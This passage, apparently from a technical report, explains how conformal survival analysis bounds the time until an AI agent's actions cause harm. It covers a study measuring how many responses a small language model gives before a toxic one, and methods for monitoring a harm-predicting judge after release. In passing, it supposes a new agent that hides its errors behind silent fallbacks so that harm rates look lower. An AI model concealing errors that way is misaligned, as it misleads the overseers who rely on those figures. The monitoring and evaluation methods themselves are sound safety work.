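For some decisions, such as how long to keep watching a change, developers need a prediction of the event's date. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, describe how to convert the output of any survival model into a lower bound L(x) on the event time T, with

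P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If α is 0.1, at least 90 percent of new cases will get as far as their bound without an event.

The method fits a model on one part of the data and corrects it on another. From the second part, it keeps only records with follow-up of at least a set length, c₀, and treats any later event time as c₀. It then adjusts the bounds until few enough events occur before them. Records with long follow-up may differ from the rest, so the method weights each kept record by P(C ≥ c₀) / P(C ≥ c₀ | x), where C is the length of follow-up.

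The method needs the censoring time C for every record, even if the event has already happened. When only a data freeze ends observation, C is the record's age, which developers always know. If C is unrelated to both the inputs and the event time, the guarantee holds for any model and any sample size. Records of AI agents usually don't meet this condition because newer records come from newer agents. The guarantee is then approximate and requires a good model of either C or the event time.

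Candès and colleagues also prove that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. A method that assumes only that censoring is independent of the event time given the inputs, and that must work for every distribution, can't do better than a lower bound on the time to the event or the end of follow-up, whichever comes first. That bound can be far too cautious. If both times are exponentially distributed, with means of 1,000 days for the event and 111 days for follow-up, the best 90 percent lower bound on the event time is 105 days, but the bound on whichever comes first is under 11 days.

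Later work made the method more flexible. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single cutoff with one that depends on the record, which can give longer bounds. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (Holmes, 2024) added upper limits. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) covers data in which the length of follow-up is unknown once the event has occurred, as it would be for users who could have left at any time.

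An action with a longer bound can still be more harmful. The correct 90 percent bound is about 122 days for action A and 22 days for action B, but A causes more harm within the year. Developers who chose the action with the longer bound would pick A, which is the error this kind of analysis is meant to prevent.

### A test on a language model's unsafe outputs

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to a language model. They measured time as the number of responses the model generates for a prompt before the first unsafe one. A prompt is censored if the budget for generating and checking responses runs out before an unsafe response is found.

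The experiment used 99,442 sentences from a dataset for measuring toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, received the first half of each sentence and wrote the rest, producing about 30 million responses in total. An automatic classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. The researchers trained a model to predict how many responses each prompt would yield before a toxic one, then used separate prompts to correct the model's bounds, aiming for 90 percent coverage.

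Davidov and colleagues used each prompt to set in advance its chance of being tested and the number of responses to test. They could not extend a test after seeing the responses, because censoring would then depend on the outcome. With this design, coverage stayed close to 90 percent at every budget they tried. A simpler allocation that ignored the prompt gave invalid bounds at small budgets, while the uncorrected model's bounds were too cautious.

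A judge's developers can't obtain 140 days of use on demand, as Davidov and colleagues could obtain more responses. But they can copy the practice of choosing which records to follow before the outcomes are known, and recording the probability of each choice. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the 90 percent guarantee applies to prompts on average and may not hold for a group selected because its bounds are high. This is a problem for a judge used to pick the best of several attempts, because the chosen actions are such a group. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones, and the toxicity labels come from a classifier, which can be wrong.

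### Monitoring after release

Once a judge is in use, a cohort-by-age table shows how outcomes accumulate. Each row covers the actions from one month, and each column gives the share of those actions with a recorded harm by a given age. Developers leave a cell empty until every action in the row has reached the column's age. The table below uses action A's harm rates and a cutoff at the end of May.

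| Month of action | By day 30 | By day 60 | By day 90 | By day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.9% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| February | 2.9% | 5.4% | 7.8% | |
| March | 2.9% | 5.4% | | |
| April, new agent | 1.0% | | | |

Reading down a column gives the same-age comparison described earlier. April's low figure could still mean either that the new agent is a third as harmful, or that it causes as much harm as before but hides errors behind silent fallbacks. In the first case, April's row will reach 4.5 percent by day 180 and 7.0 percent by day 365. In the second, with the 900-day mean delay used earlier, it will reach 5.4 and 10.0 percent. With 1,000 actions a month, chance alone moves the day-180 figure by about 0.7 points, so developers may need most of a year to tell which explanation is right.

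Recording when each harm began, as well as when somebody reported it, can reveal changes in reporting delays sooner. For example, an invoice bug might produce its first wrong invoice in week two but go unreported until day 140. If such gaps grow from month to month, people are probably noticing harms more slowly. This check misses harms that nobody has reported yet, so it understates any slowdown. A new error-monitoring tool can also shorten the gap without making the agent safer.

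Changes in the judge's measured accuracy are easy to misread, because some measures depend on how common harm is. Suppose the judge flags 80 percent of harmful actions and 10 percent of harmless ones. If the share of harmful actions falls from 20 to 5 percent, precision (the share of flagged actions that are harmful) drops from 67 to 30 percent, although the judge is no worse at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall (the share of harmful cases that the model flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged). In their tests, a detector based on these two measures raised no excess false alarms when only the mix of outcomes changed. When a class has no confirmed cases, they leave its measure blank, because software that fills in 0 or 100 percent creates false jumps. Early recall covers only harms that surface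 quickly, so it can be high even if the judge misses harms that take longer to appear.

Some checks need no outcomes. Using 20 open-source projects, Chitsazian and colleagues checked whether the features driving a defect predictor's individual predictions had shifted. Such a check can reveal that the agent has begun to write a different kind of code. It would miss a change if the code looks the same to the judge but its harms take longer to appear.

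The strongest check is to randomly select a group of actions each month, as they occur, and follow all of them to the target horizon, including those of users who leave. Like the random audits described earlier, this gives an unbiased harm rate if the follow-up finds the harms. With 500 actions and a true rate of 15 percent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Finding no harm would rule out only rates above 0.6 percent, so a rare disaster could easily be missed. The result also arrives a year late, and close attention may lead people to fix faults that would otherwise have caused harm.

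Developers should also retrain the judge when late outcomes contradict its predictions. Suppose the judge predicts 20 defect reports between day 60 and day 180 for one month's changes, and 35 arrive. If the prediction were correct and the reports independent, a count that high would occur less than once in 500 months. Developers should set a strict threshold for retraining, because a monthly check with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 46 percent chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year.

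Regular retraining helps even without an alarm, because defect predictors get worse with age, as Sahar and colleagues also found. But retraining on the late reports mostly fits the judge to the agent that caused them. If developers are already training a newer agent on the judge's scores, they would do better to stop using those scores as a reward until they have corrected the delay estimates and repeated the historical replay.
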